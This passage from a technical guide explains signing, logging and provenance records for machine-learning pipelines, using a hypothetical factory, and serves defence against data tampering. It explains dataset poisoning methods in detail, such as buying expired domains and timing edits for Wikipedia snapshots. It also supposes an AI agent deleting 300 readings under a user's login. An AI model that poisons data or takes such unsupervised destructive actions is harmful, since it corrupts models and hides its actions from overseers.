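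The administrator could also switch off logging from 01:45 to 02:15, and the log proofs would still succeed. The server should therefore record any change to the logging settings before applying it, and send that entry to another computer at once. She might stop the logging program without changing its settings, so the program should also write a routine entry every minute. Thirty missing entries would show that the log was down for half an hour, but not what she did in that time.

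### Signing and checking an artifact

An access event is the server's account of what technician 2 did. A signature is evidence that she produces herself, and a customer can check it without trusting the factory's server. Her signing program does the following:

1. Compute the digest of the label file.
2. Write a short statement containing the file's name, its digest and the kind of claim she is making.
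3. Sign the statement with her private key.
4. Save the statement and signature beside the labels, together with a certificate that links her public key to her name.

Gan and Ghodsi adopt Sigstore's layered version of this. The innermost layer is a statement in the format of in-toto, a framework for recording the steps of a software supply chain. An envelope around it adds the signature, and an outer bundle adds the certificate or public key.

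Before the data engineer's cleaning script uses the labels, it should make these checks and stop if any of them fails:

1. Compute the file's digest again and compare it with the one in the statement.
2. Check the signature using the public key in the certificate.
3. Check that a trusted authority issued the certificate, and that it was valid at the time of signing.
4. Compare the name in the certificate with the name the script expects for this file.

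The last check, which compares the signer's name with the expected one, is the easiest to leave out. Without it, anyone with a valid certificate can replace the labels and sign the replacement. The expected name has to come from the script's own settings, because an intruder who can replace the labels can also replace the files beside them. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives a verification command for signed models in which the user enters both the signer's claimed identity and the login provider that vouches for it.

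In OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), the security engineer Mihai Maruseac describes several accounts on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that offer versions of Llama, Meta's language model. Only one of the accounts is Meta's. He says security researchers run the others to show that a familiar model name doesn't prove who published the model. Each of these impostors could sign its copy, and the signature would pass the first three checks.

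### Stolen keys and departed employees

Traditionally, technician 2 would keep one private key for a year or more, and a certification authority would issue a certificate for it. If someone stole the key, the authority would revoke the certificate, declaring it invalid before its expiry date. Every program that checks her signatures would then need to receive notice of the revocation. A program that can't reach the authority must either stop work or risk accepting a signature forged with the stolen key.

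Sigstore replaces the long-lived key with a login. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, signing works like this:

1. The signing program makes a new pair of keys in memory.
2. Technician 2 logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub, which issues a token confirming her identity.
3. Fulcio, Sigstore's certification authority, checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate for the new public key in her name.
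4. The program signs the file and discards the private key.
5. The program records the signature and certificate in Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log.

Someone can still verify the signature a year later, after the certificate has expired, because the log's timestamp shows that the certificate was valid at the time of signing.

| Event | Long-lived key | Sigstore |
|---|---|---|
| Thief copies the private key | Can sign until the authority revokes the certificate and checkers learn of it | Can sign only during the certificate's short life |
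| Thief takes over the login | Gains nothing if the key is on separate hardware | Can get new certificates until the factory recovers the account |
| Employee leaves | The authority revokes the certificate | The factory closes the account |
| Her earlier signatures | Stay valid if the factory can date them to before the revocation | Stay valid, because the log dates them |
| Thief's forged signature | Fails once checkers know of the revocation, unless it carries a trusted earlier date | Still passes |

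The last row shows a drawback of Sigstore's design. Sigstore uses short-lived certificates to avoid revocation, so when the factory discovers a forgery, it has no certificate to revoke and has to keep its own list of digests to refuse.

Sigstore also leaves users to monitor for stolen logins. Fulcio follows the Certificate Transparency model, so technician 2 can search a public log for certificates she never requested. Sigstore warns that misconduct by Fulcio or Rekor may go unnoticed if no outsider watches the logs. OpenSSF's draft progress report, *2026 Q1 Sigstore* (2026), describes a website for monitoring Rekor as still under construction.

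If technician 2 signed as "labelling2@" and her successor inherits the address after her account is closed, the two can't be told apart by name. The factory should never reuse an address that has signed anything, and should put an end date on each name its scripts accept.

### OpenSSF Model Signing

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that supports Sigstore, has adapted this kind of signing to machine learning. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full release in April. In June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) described the file format, in which a manifest lists every file in a bundle with its digest. One signature covers the whole manifest, so swapping a configuration file would invalidate the signature. A signer can use Sigstore,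 a company's own certificates, a self-signed certificate or a bare key. A bare key carries no name, so the factory would need its own list of who holds which key.

Several large organisations use the format. NVIDIA signs each version of the models in its catalogue. Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets, signs models as users upload them and verifies the signatures on its own servers. A draft report by the project's working group, OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026), also lists IBM and Cohere as users. The package page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released that October, lists the software as alpha. In the July 2026 podcast, Maruseac, who leads the working group, said version 1.2 would come soon.

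Support for datasets has moved slowly. The June 2025 description already included datasets among the files a signed bundle can hold, and a month later Maruseac (2025), in *From Model to Trust*, presented the extension to datasets at a conference. A year after that, he still described signing datasets as something the project wants to do. The software treats a model as a folder of files, so by his account the developers need to change little except the label that identifies the contents as a model. The factory could probably sign its training folder today, although the resulting statement would identify the data as a model. The manifest holds only one digest per file, however, so if someone flipped a training label, the data engineer would still need a Merkle tree to find the row.

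The bigger change planned for version 2 concerns other signed claims, such as a test score or a statement that one model is a compressed version of another. At present each claim needs its own file, and a long development process could produce dozens. The working group has proposed a single file with one signed claim per line. Maruseac points out that somebody could delete a line. If the quality manager signs a report that the June model misses faults on motor 9, anyone who wants to hide the report can remove its line, and the remaining signatures will still be valid. Someone checking the file can detect the deletion only if they already know which claims to expect.

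### Checking signatures against a plan

The in-toto framework supplies such a list of expected claims. Before any work starts, the person responsible for the pipeline signs a plan, called a layout, that names the steps and who may perform each one. Whoever performs a step then signs an attestation containing the digests of its inputs and outputs. Part of the factory's layout might look like this:

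| Step | Who may sign | Required inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Technicians 1, 2 and 3 | Raw readings | Labels |
| Label approval | Quality manager | Labels from the labelling step | The same labels, unchanged |
| Preparation | Cleaning job | Raw readings, approved labels | Training set, test set |
| Training | Monthly training job | Training set from the preparation step, training script | Model |

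To check the June model, the operations engineer's software verifies the layout's signature with a public key it already holds and checks the layout's expiry date. It looks for an attestation for every step from a party the layout allows. It then compares digests along the chain to confirm that the training set used in training is the one that preparation produced. If an attestation is missing or two digests differ, it rejects the model.

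Suppose technician 2 takes the finished training set, relabels 2,000 faults on motor 9 as "normal", and saves it using a permission that somebody forgot to remove. She then uses her own login to sign the altered file as the output of the preparation step.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| The file matches the digest in her statement | Pass |
| The signature matches her certificate | Pass |
| A trusted authority issued the certificate | Pass |
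| The signer works for the factory | Pass |
| The layout allows her to perform preparation | Fail |

Her statement describes the file and the signer correctly. It fails only because the layout reserves the preparation step for the cleaning job. If she had entered the same false labels during the labelling step, she would have been a permitted signer, and only the quality manager could still have blocked the labels by refusing approval.

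Maruseac describes a real case of this kind, in which interns tampered with another intern's checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model). The training job restarted from the altered copy and produced a less accurate model. If the job had accepted only checkpoints signed by its own earlier run, it should have rejected the altered copy, provided the interns couldn't sign as that job.

By default, an in-toto layout allows files that no rule mentions, so each list of rules should end with one that forbids all other files. Otherwise, an extra file of labels could enter the training step without breaking any rule. A layout can also require several parties to perform a step and get identical results. This suits the cleaning script, which should produce the same output on two computers, but not labelling, because two honest technicians will disagree about some readings.

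*Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, strongly recommends that producers make signed claims about their artifacts. The buyer of a model still has to decide whose claims to accept, and can record that decision in a layout.

### Accounts that don't identify the actor

If the three technicians share a login called "labelling", the identity field holds the same word for all of them. The factory also can't enforce its approval rule, because one person can save a file and approve it under the same account. Giving each technician her own login is a simple fix for both problems.

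Programs need identities too, and a password shared by several scripts is no better than a shared login. The token that Sigstore requires before signing can identify an email address, a service account or an automated workflow. The workflow is usually the most informative, since it connects the signature to a particular job. But anyone who can edit the training job's instructions can make it sign whatever they like. In the layout above, the machine-learning engineer who configures the job can do this, so changes to its configuration need an approver as much as changes to the labels do.

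Actions are harder to attribute when an AI agent works under a person's login. Suppose the data engineer asks an agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by itself, to tidy the readings. It runs in her session, classifies 300 readings from motor 9 as errors, and deletes them. The access event lists the data engineer and her hardware key. She may never have seen the deletion, but nobody can confirm that from the record. She could also delete the readings herself and blame the agent.

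The agent should have its own identity and fewer permissions than she has, and its access events should include a tenth field naming the person it is working for. Requiring her to touch her hardware key for each signature would give some evidence that a human was present, although people soon learn to touch the key without reading the request. The OpenSSF working group's draft report lists secure identities for agents among the ideas the group is exploring. It also describes donated prototype code for signing agent cards, which are files that describe an agent to other agents. A signed card can show who published an agent but not who told it to delete 300 readings.

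### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no single person can both make a change and approve or conceal it. The signed provenance database that the NSA and its partners recommend offers little protection if one administrator controls the data, the log and the permissions.

Control of the login system is the easiest power to overlook. An administrator who can reset technician 2's password can log in as her, obtain a genuine Sigstore certificate in her name and sign new labels. Sigstore acknowledges that a compromised identity provider can lead to unauthorised certificates, and relies on the public log to expose them. In the factory, technician 2 or someone acting for her therefore has to check the log for signatures she didn't make.

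A small factory can divide the work like this:

| Duty | Holder |
|---|---|
| Running the storage server | Storage administrator |
| Managing logins and hardware keys | An outside IT company |
| Approving permission changes and signing the layout | Quality manager |
| Keeping copies of the log's signed heads | The insurer |

This division of responsibility fails if two of these parties collude, or if the IT company gives the storage administrator an emergency account and forgets about it. Sigstore divides responsibility for its root of trust, which authenticates the keys its services use, among five keyholders from different companies and universities.

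Technicians 2 and 3 may each approve labels, but neither should approve her own, so this permission depends on the file. Bertino and colleagues describe provenance-based access control, in which the server checks an artifact's history to determine who may use it. The server could then look up who labelled a batch and reject that person's approval.

### Signatures that must outlast their cryptography

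A factory that runs the same motors for 20 years may need to show in 2046 who approved a model in 2026. transparency.dev's *TrustFabric and Post-Quantum* explains that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could calculate private keys from public ones, allowing someone to forge today's signatures. No such computer exists yet, but Google has set 2029 as its target for moving to signatures that should resist one. In a 2024 draft, cited by Sigstore (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology proposed deprecating current algorithms by 2030 and disallowing them by 2035.

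The leading replacement is ML-DSA, which the institute standardised in 2024. Its main drawback is the size of its signatures. *Quantum Proofing Sigstore* (Conner, 2026) gives 3,309 bytes for a mid-strength ML-DSA signature, against at most 72 bytes for the signatures Sigstore uses now. If the factory's sensors signed each of a million readings separately, the signatures would take up 3.3 gigabytes instead of 72 megabytes, for only 100 megabytes of readings. Signing one Merkle root for each batch of readings avoids nearly all of this overhead.

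Conner, an engineer at Red Hat, demonstrated three ways of adding such signatures to Sigstore:

| Design | What gains a quantum-resistant signature | Size of one signed bundle | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Sigstore | Nothing | 6.5 KB | Forgeable with a quantum computer |
| Hybrid log | Log entries and heads | 16.9 KB | Certificates remain forgeable, though the log can expose forgeries |
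| Hybrid certificates | Each certificate | 43.6 KB | Certificates grow about tenfold |
| Merkle tree certificates | Each batch of certificates | 15.1 KB | Every checking program must change, and signers wait for a batch to fill |

The hybrid log can be combined with either certificate design, but the signature on the artifact itself is still the old kind in every combination. Old records are still protected, but only if the checking program requires the log entry. A forger who calculated technician 2's one-use key in 2040 would also need a log entry from the few minutes in 2026 when her certificate was valid, and quantum-resistant log signatures would stop him from forging one.

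Sigstore's developers originally allowed only one signing algorithm throughout the system. *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, defends that choice by citing a well-known flaw in software for web login tokens. Each token named the algorithm for checking it, and some programs accepted "none" as the algorithm, so anyone could forge a token. Trail of Bits has since helped add a choice of algorithms to Sigstore. Users pick from a fixed list of tested combinations, and the verifier's own settings determine which are acceptable, regardless of what the signed file contains.

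The public Sigstore service isn't yet ready to use quantum-resistant signatures throughout, although the joint guidance of May 2025 recommends them. In 2025 the project planned to wait for well-tested software libraries. By early 2026 its community had proposed a timetable, but in May 2026 Conner still listed the choice of design as undecided. A factory that needs such signatures sooner could run a private Sigstore service and supply its own ML-DSA software, but this would be a lot of work.

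### Who may read the records

The record that helps an investigator would also help an attacker, because it shows which accounts have administrator rights, which people log in with only a password, and when logging last stopped. Technician 2's entries also reveal her working hours, her breaks and how often a colleague rejected her labels, which a manager could use to discipline her.

Ordinary file permissions don't suit such records well, because the sensitive part may be a connection between two entries. Bertino and colleagues propose rules that refer to paths through the provenance graph. In their sample policy, anyone may read a document's record for research, provided that a scientist controlled the process that generated the document. The factory could similarly let its insurer follow the June model back to the label approval but no further. The purpose condition is the weak part of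 the sample policy, since a server can record a reader's claim to be doing research but can't verify it.

In the provenance chain that Pan and colleagues describe, a user can encrypt the details of a change and include key information that lets chosen auditors read them. The factory's storage administrator could then back up the records without seeing those details.

Bertino and colleagues suggest shortening the record when exporting it to outsiders, so that it attributes a document to a department and not to individuals. Replacing "technician 2" with "labelling team" changes the digest and invalidates the technician's signature, so the factory would have to sign the shortened version itself. The factory could also answer questions without handing over the record. The insurer might ask whether a second person approved every batch in June and receive a yes or no. Either way, the insurer has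 to trust the factory unless an independent auditor can check the shortened version or the answer against the full record.

By contrast, the certificates in the public Sigstore log contain the signer's identity. If technician 2 signs with her work address, that address enters a log that nobody can edit, so the factory can't remove it when she leaves. The factory could have her sign through a private Sigstore service, which the model-signing software has supported since version 1.1. Outsiders wouldn't see the private log by default, so the factory would have to send them the log's signed heads.

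## Records for data collection, labelling and preparation

While collecting, labelling and preparing data, the factory has to record which sensor each reading came from, why a label changed and which script produced the training set. Access events and signatures protect files the factory already holds, but they can't show these details.

### Collection

A signature protects a reading only from the moment of signing, so the sensor is the best place to sign. If only the gateway signs, anyone who controls the gateway can change a reading first and sign it afterwards. Suppose the factory also downloads public recordings of failing bearings, because its own motors rarely fail. Its collection records might look like this:

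| What to record | Factory entry | Who signs | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device identity | Sensor 17, with a private key that stays in its chip | Sensor 17 | Readings that other equipment sends in its name |
| Firmware version and digest | Version 4.2, 9b03… | A security chip in the sensor | Altered or outdated software in the sensor |
| Sequence number and time of reading | No. 25,117, 2 June, 06:14:20 | Sensor 17 | Missing, repeated or reordered readings |
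| Time of arrival | 2 June, 06:14:21 | Gateway | Old readings that someone held back and sent later |
| Retrieval address and time | Web address of a bearing recording, 2 June, 09:30 | Download job | A recording from a site the factory didn't intend to use |
| Digest at first receipt | 3f8c… | Gateway or download job | Any later change to the data |

Firmware is the software built into a device. A sensor with altered firmware can sign false readings with its genuine key and still report the old version number. The firmware entry is strong evidence only if a separate chip computes the firmware's digest before the firmware starts. Many cheap sensors have no such chip, so the factory can record only which version the maintenance crew installed on them.

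The digest recorded when the data first arrives is the baseline for every later comparison, but the factory also needs a clean copy of the data. *Trainwreck* (2023) describes an attack on image classifiers that alters training images so slightly that a person looking through them would probably miss the changes. The paper recommends keeping a guaranteed-clean copy alongside the digests. With digests alone, the factory could detect such a change but couldn't undo it.

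### Expired web domains

The bearing recordings need more care than the sensor readings, because the factory doesn't control where they come from. Many large public datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions. The publisher leaves out the images themselves because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, and each user downloads them again, sometimes years later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could exploit the delay. They called the attack split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the user see different content at the same address:

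1. The publisher finds an image on a website and lists its address with a caption.
2. The website's owner stops paying for the domain name, and it expires.
3. The attacker buys the name and puts a different image at the old address.
4. Users download the attacker's image with the original caption.

In 2023, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images, for $60 a year. The same amount would have bought the same share of COYO-700M, another large image dataset. "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" states in its text that $1,000 could buy 0.02% to 0.79% across ten datasets, but its table gives 0.01% to 0.61%.

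Older datasets were more exposed. Expired domains hosted 6.48% of the images in PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010, against 0.29% in LAION-2B-en from 2022. But even COYO-700M was exposed on the day it came out. Its publishers had spent nearly a year collecting the links, and some domains had already expired, so $1,000 would have bought the domains hosting 0.1% of the dataset.

To test whether such small shares matter, Carlini and colleagues trained an image model on their own altered copy of LAION-400M. They chose ten images and tried to make the model mistake each for a particular object. For each, they replaced 1,000 training images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and left the captions unchanged. The attack worked on 60% of the targets. In a second experiment, they tried to make a safety filter classify ten harmless images as unsafe, and succeeded for about 90% of them. Both percentages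 are rough because each experiment had only ten targets.

They also bought six expired domains for each dataset and counted requests, without serving any images. They logged over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They searched two of the datasets for signs of earlier attempts at the attack and found none. The one suspicious domain in Conceptual Captions 3M, a set of 3.3 million captioned images, was returning advertisements.

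Carlini and colleagues looked for domains where both the images and the owner had changed since the dataset came out. The factory could add each domain's registration date to its download record when it downloads a recording. It could then see that a site listed in 2021 had a new owner in 2025.

### Edits timed for a snapshot

Other datasets are copies of a live website. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping its live pages and publishes snapshots for them to use. At the time of the study, these snapshots started on the 1st and 20th of each month. Anyone can edit a page, and volunteers reverse many malicious edits within minutes. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker edits a page just before the snapshot reaches it. Volunteers then repair the live page, but the snapshot still contains the malicious version.

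The attacker has to predict when the snapshot will reach a given article. Wikipedia's software copied articles in order of ID number, at a nearly constant speed, and took almost a day to finish. Carlini and colleagues could usually use the timing of one snapshot to predict the next to within about 30 minutes. They also estimated from Wikipedia's edit history that 32% of reversals took more than an hour. From these figures, they calculated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of the articles in English Wikipedia. Of the 35 other language editions they analysed, 22 were easier to poison, with a rate of 25.3% in the most exposed edition.

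They made no edits to test this. The 6.5% estimate doesn't account for account bans or limits on how fast one person can edit, which they expected would keep a real attacker below that figure. But it also assumes only one attempt per article, and a persistent attacker could try again.

The factory could have the same problem if it exports its labels for retraining at midnight on the first of every month. Technician 2 could change 2,000 labels at 23:50 and restore them at 00:10. The training set would contain the false labels, but anyone who opened the label database the next morning would find nothing wrong. Anyone who checked the access events would see both edits.

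Carlini and colleagues proposed two remedies for Wikipedia. The first is to copy articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker who can't predict when an article will be copied has to keep a bad edit in place for much longer. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this would protect about 90% of articles, given that volunteers take an average of 2.5 hours to find vandalism. The second is to hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. Volunteers reverse about 50% of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. The factory could similarly hold its export for a day and compare it with the current labels before training.

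### Digest checks for downloaded data

A publisher can stop split-view poisoning by recording a digest of each image when first collecting it. An attacker's replacement image has a different digest, so the download program discards it. Digests don't stop frontrunning, because the malicious edit is already on the page when the publisher takes the snapshot. The publisher computes the digest from the poisoned page, so every user's copy matches it.

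The main cost of digest checks is that they also reject harmless changes. A website that compresses its images again or uploads sharper versions changes every digest. Carlini and colleagues had an original copy of Conceptual Captions 3M from 2018 and downloaded the images again in 2023:

| Images | Number |
|---|---|
| In the original dataset | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
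| Still online with a matching digest | 1.1 million |

A strict check would therefore discard 1.8 million images that were still available, most of them probably harmless. A perceptual hash, which is designed to stay the same when an image is resized or compressed, would keep more of them. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's.

After Carlini and colleagues warned the publishers, six datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions 3M, added SHA-256 digests of their images, but three other large datasets released after the first version of the paper had none. Digests also do little if download scripts don't check them. PubFig and FaceScrub, another face dataset, already had digests, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

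The image downloader *img2dataset* accounted for about three-quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains. Carlini and colleagues added an option to verify images against the publisher's SHA-256 digests, but by default the program computes a digest for every image without comparing it with the publisher's. LAION-400M's publishers also made the digests optional. Carlini and colleagues attributed this to many people preferring an accurate model to a secure one.

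LAION (2024), the non-profit behind the LAION datasets, reports in its announcement of Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned set of 5.5 billion links, that it computed image digests in early 2023 in response to the poisoning study. LAION relies on these digests to keep unchecked images out when users assemble a training set, which works only if the user's program compares them. The digests also had the unplanned benefit of letting LAION find and remove links to suspected child sexual abuse images without opening the links.

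The announcement specifies MD5 digests, which are weaker than SHA-256. An attacker who supplies the original image can prepare a harmless and a poisoned version with the same MD5 digest, then substitute the poisoned one after the publisher has recorded the digest. Nobody has published a practical way to match the MD5 digest of an image that somebody else made, so *Trainwreck* overstates the danger to such images when it warns that an attacker may easily pad a poisoned file until its digest matches the original's.

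Some training software now includes its own dataset checks. OpenFL, for example, is software for training a model on data that stays with several organisations. Its *Verifiable Datasets and Data Sources* describes how to give a dataset one root digest and verify either the whole dataset or a single file against it.

The NSA and its partners base their 2025 advice on web-scale data largely on the study by Carlini and colleagues. They want publishers to attach a digest to every item and periodically download the items again to check for changes, and users to discard anything that fails the check. They don't mention how much harmless data this could remove. For snapshots, they recommend random order, a delay for review, and using only those that a trusted party has verified.

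Their figures need to be read with the original paper. They write that roughly $1,000 can often buy enough of a dataset to poison it, and $60 in some cases, but do not say what share of the data these sums would buy. They also say that analysis "demonstrated" the 6.5% figure for Wikipedia, although it is an estimate from past edits.

### Pages with no trusted original

Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train language models, has neither a verified original nor moderators. As with a Wikipedia snapshot, a digest doesn't help if the page was already poisoned when the crawler copied it. The crawler also can't detect poisoning by measuring how much a page has changed since the last visit, because honest owners also rewrite their pages completely.

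Carlini and colleagues suggested looking for agreement between websites, for example by accepting an image and caption only if they appear together on many sites. An attacker would then have to control many sites. The NSA and its partners repeat this suggestion. They also advise organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly to avoid using it until better infrastructure exists.

Agreement is useful only if the sites are independent. Fifty sites that copied a caption from one news agency amount to one source, and one person can own fifty domains. The rule would also remove anything that appears on a single site, which includes most specialised material. For example, the factory wants rare recordings of failing bearings, which are unlikely to appear on many sites.

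### Content Credentials

Agreement between sites would matter less if each file carried evidence of its own source. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for this, called Content Credentials. A camera or editing program attaches a signed manifest to a photograph, video or sound recording. The manifest contains a digest of the content and can record the device, the edits and the "ingredients", meaning the earlier files used to make this one.

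A valid credential ties these claims to a key and to this exact file, but the claims can still be false. A camera that photographs a picture on a screen will sign the result as a normal photograph, and an editing program may correctly record "colour adjusted" for an image that was already misleading.

C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends the standard to datasets, citing Stokes and colleagues on the ways an attacker can poison a pipeline. It covers several arrangements:

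| Dataset | Where the credential goes |
|---|---|
| One file of text or binary data | A separate "sidecar" file, with the address and digest of the dataset |
| Many media files | One credential for the whole set, listing each file as an ingredient; each file can have its own credential too |
| A large collection in folders | One list of addresses and digests for each part of the collection |
| A compressed file | A credential for the uncompressed file, listing the compressed one as an ingredient |

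The factory could put its sensor readings in one file with a sidecar and keep any existing credentials on the bearing recordings. The sample code needs some care because one entry specifies SHA-1, an old hash function for which researchers have created different files with the same digest.

C2PA also claims that a signature traceable to a sensing device gives assurance that the input isn't part of an attempt to copy a model or extract its training data. The signature makes invented inputs harder to submit, but someone who controls a real sensor can expose it to whatever conditions they like and collect signed readings.

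The guidance doesn't discuss what happens when a file loses its credential. Many websites and programs drop metadata when they resize or convert a file, often unintentionally. A checking program then finds no manifest and can't verify anything. An attacker can also alter a signed photograph and strip its credential, which leaves a file that looks like any other unsigned photograph. C2PA's main standard allows a watermark or a perceptual fingerprint to help find a lost manifest in an online store, though these are less exact than a digest.

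A missing credential is therefore suspicious only where the recipient expected one. The factory can reject any unsigned reading from sensor 17, because it knows that sensor 17 signs everything. If it applied the same rule to web recordings, it would probably reject almost all of them. Keeping credentials and digests in a separate list also prevents the factory's own programs from accidentally stripping them when converting a file.

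### Props for private web data

Content Credentials require someone to sign the data at its source, which most private websites don't do. Suppose another plant uses the same motors and offers to sell the factory its readings, which it keeps in the motor maker's customer portal. The plant's manager can log in and download the readings as a spreadsheet, but he can also edit it before sending it to the factory, perhaps to hide a fault he should have reported.

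The factory can't use a recording of the portal's encrypted session to prove to anyone else what data the motor maker sent. The connection uses TLS, which lets the manager verify that he is connected to the motor maker and that nobody altered the data on the way. But the portal doesn't sign the data, and both ends of the connection hold the same secret keys, so the manager could have produced any of the recorded messages himself.

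Juels and Koushanfar (2024), in *Props for Machine-Learning Security*, propose a solution called props, short for protected pipelines. In their example, Alice logs in to her hospital's website through a company's app, and the app passes her health record to the company with a proof that the hospital's website supplied it. The hospital doesn't have to change its website or even know about the app. They describe two ways to produce the proof:

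- A program runs in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of a processor that can sign a statement about the code it runs. The program fetches the data from the website, and the signed statement shows that unmodified code did so.
- A cryptographic method, often called zkTLS, needs no special hardware. In DECO, the first such system, the user and the checking party each hold part of the secret key during the session. The user has to commit to the data she received before she learns the rest of the key, so she can't forge a different response.

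The other plant could also remove its employees' names before sending the readings. The prop would then prove that the factory received the portal's data with a particular filter applied. A filter that dropped every overheated motor would also come with a valid proof, so Juels and Koushanfar suggest that recipients accept only filters from an approved list.

The components exist, but the paper is a proposal and reports no measurements of cost or reliability. Juels and Koushanfar acknowledge that researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from trusted execution environments. Like a signature, a prop can't correct wrong readings in the motor maker's portal.

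### Labelling

Once the factory has its readings, the technicians label them. The factory already requires each technician to use her own login and sign her files. Labelling needs these records as well:

| What to record | Factory entry | Who signs | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and label together | Digest of reading 521 with the label "bearing fault" | Technician 2 | A later change to either, or a label moved to another reading |
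| Annotator identity | Technician 2 | Technician 2, with her own key | Labels from someone who had no right to add them |
| Label revisions | Revision 2: "normal" changed to "bearing fault", 5 June, after an inspection | Whoever made the revision | Quiet relabelling, or the return of an old label |
| Second opinion | "Bearing fault" | Technician 3 | Labels on which the two technicians disagree |
| Labelling instructions | Fault guide, edition 7 | Quality manager | A change of definition that altered many labels at once |

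Signing the readings and the labels as separate files does not protect the match between them. If the label file is a plain list in the same order as the readings, someone could replace the readings with an older signed file that has the same rows in a different order. Both signatures would still be valid, but the labels would be matched to the wrong readings.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) proposes signing each data item together with its label, so that a change to either invalidates the signature. An attacker could then affect only new data, and the factory could return to an earlier version it knows is good. Technician 2 can sign one Merkle root for all the data-label pairs in a session.

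A signature on each pair doesn't show which version is current. Technician 2 labelled reading 521 "normal" on 3 June and corrected it to "bearing fault" on 5 June. Both signatures are valid, so an intruder can restore the 3 June pair without forging a signature. The factory can detect this if each pair includes a revision number and the log shows the latest one.

An attacker could also alter a reading before it reaches the technician. Even if she labels it correctly and signs it, the model could learn something false from the altered values. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* accepts that this attack is still possible, but argues that it takes much more skill than flipping a label. The sensor's signature from the collection stage would expose the alteration, as long as the labelling program checks the signature before showing her the reading.

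Second opinions cost more than any other record, so the factory may collect them for only a random 5% of a million readings. If technician 2 enters 2,000 false labels, about 100 will be in the sample. Honest technicians also disagree, and if they do so on 2% of readings, the sample will contain about 1,000 ordinary disagreements. An extra 100 would be hard to notice in the total, but easier to notice if the records showed that technician 2 entered all 100 disputed labels and that all of them were for motor 9.

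### Preparation

The data engineer's cleaning script then removes bad readings, converts units and divides the rows into a training set and a test set. Another computer can repeat all of this, provided that the factory records every input:

| What to record | Factory entry | Who signs | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digests of the inputs | Merkle roots of the June readings and approved labels | Cleaning job | Data that the factory never approved |
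| Digest of the script and its settings | 5d20…, with an upper limit of 150 degrees | Data engineer, and a colleague who reviewed it | A changed script or limit |
| Digest of the container | c81e… | Cleaning job | An altered software library |
| Removed rows | List of row numbers, each with a reason | Cleaning job | Selective deletion |
| Division of the rows | Random seed 4471, and the list of rows in each set | Cleaning job | Faults moved out of the training set, or the same rows in both sets |
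| Digests of the outputs | Merkle roots of the training set and test set | Cleaning job | Changes after preparation |

To check the June training set, an auditor runs the recorded script on the recorded inputs and compares the digest of the result with the one recorded for the original output. If the digests match, nobody added, removed or edited rows by hand.

This works only if the script produces identical output every time. If it divides the rows at random without a recorded seed, each run produces a different training set. Small rounding differences between processors or library versions can also change a digest, so the script should round its results to a fixed number of decimal places before saving them.

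The division of the rows into training and test sets needs a record because someone can poison a model without changing any reading or label. If an engineer moves all of motor 9's faults from the training set to the test set, the model has no examples of them to learn from. Leaving the faults out of both sets has the same effect and also hides the problem from the quality manager. C2PA lists the division of a dataset and the order in which the model receives the data as possible targets of attack, and recommends a separate credential for each part of the dataset. Statistics on the parts can show whether the training and test sets resemble each other. C2PA says they can also prove that the parts are representative of the real world, but that comparison needs data from outside both sets.

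Matching digests also don't rule out a script that falsifies the data. If the data engineer adds a line that lowers every temperature above 90 degrees to 90, overheating motors look almost normal, yet every rerun gives the same training set and all the digests match. A reviewer can find the line only by reading the script, and can then use the recorded digest to identify which months' models were trained on its output.

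## Records for training and evaluation

An auditor can now reproduce the June training set from approved readings and labels. The next record has to show that the June model was trained on that set. Recording a digest of each isn't enough, because nobody can work back from a model's digest to its data.

### What a training record binds together

To save time, the factory starts each month from a general vibration model that it once downloaded and trains it further on the new data. Its record for June might look like this:

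| What to record | Factory entry | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset root | Merkle root of the June training set | Training on a different file |
| Code | Digest of the training script | A script that skips or alters rows |
| Container | Digest of the software environment | An altered library |
| Base model | Digest of the vibration model | A different starting model |
| Configuration | Batches of 100 rows, five passes, equal weight for every motor | A setting that makes the job ignore motor 9 |
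| Random seeds | 8812 | A seed chosen for its effect |
| Order of data | Digest of the row numbers in the order the job read them | Rows that the job skipped, repeated or moved |
| Checkpoints | Digest of the model after each pass | A model swapped in partway through |
| Identity | Monthly training job, which the machine-learning engineer started at 22:00 | A run that nobody authorised |
| Final model | f2a6… | A later replacement |

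One signature should cover all ten entries, so that nobody can pair June's dataset root with a model from another run.

Records should cover the training configuration as carefully as the data, because an engineer could set the weight of motor 9's rows to zero and get a model that learns nothing from them, even though the dataset root is correct. The engineer could also train 50 models with different seeds and keep the one that performs worst on motor 9. That model's record would be accurate in every field, so the log needs an entry at the start of each run to show the 49 abandoned runs.

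### Evaluation and the swapped test set

The evaluation record needs its own entries:

| What to record | Factory entry |
|---|---|
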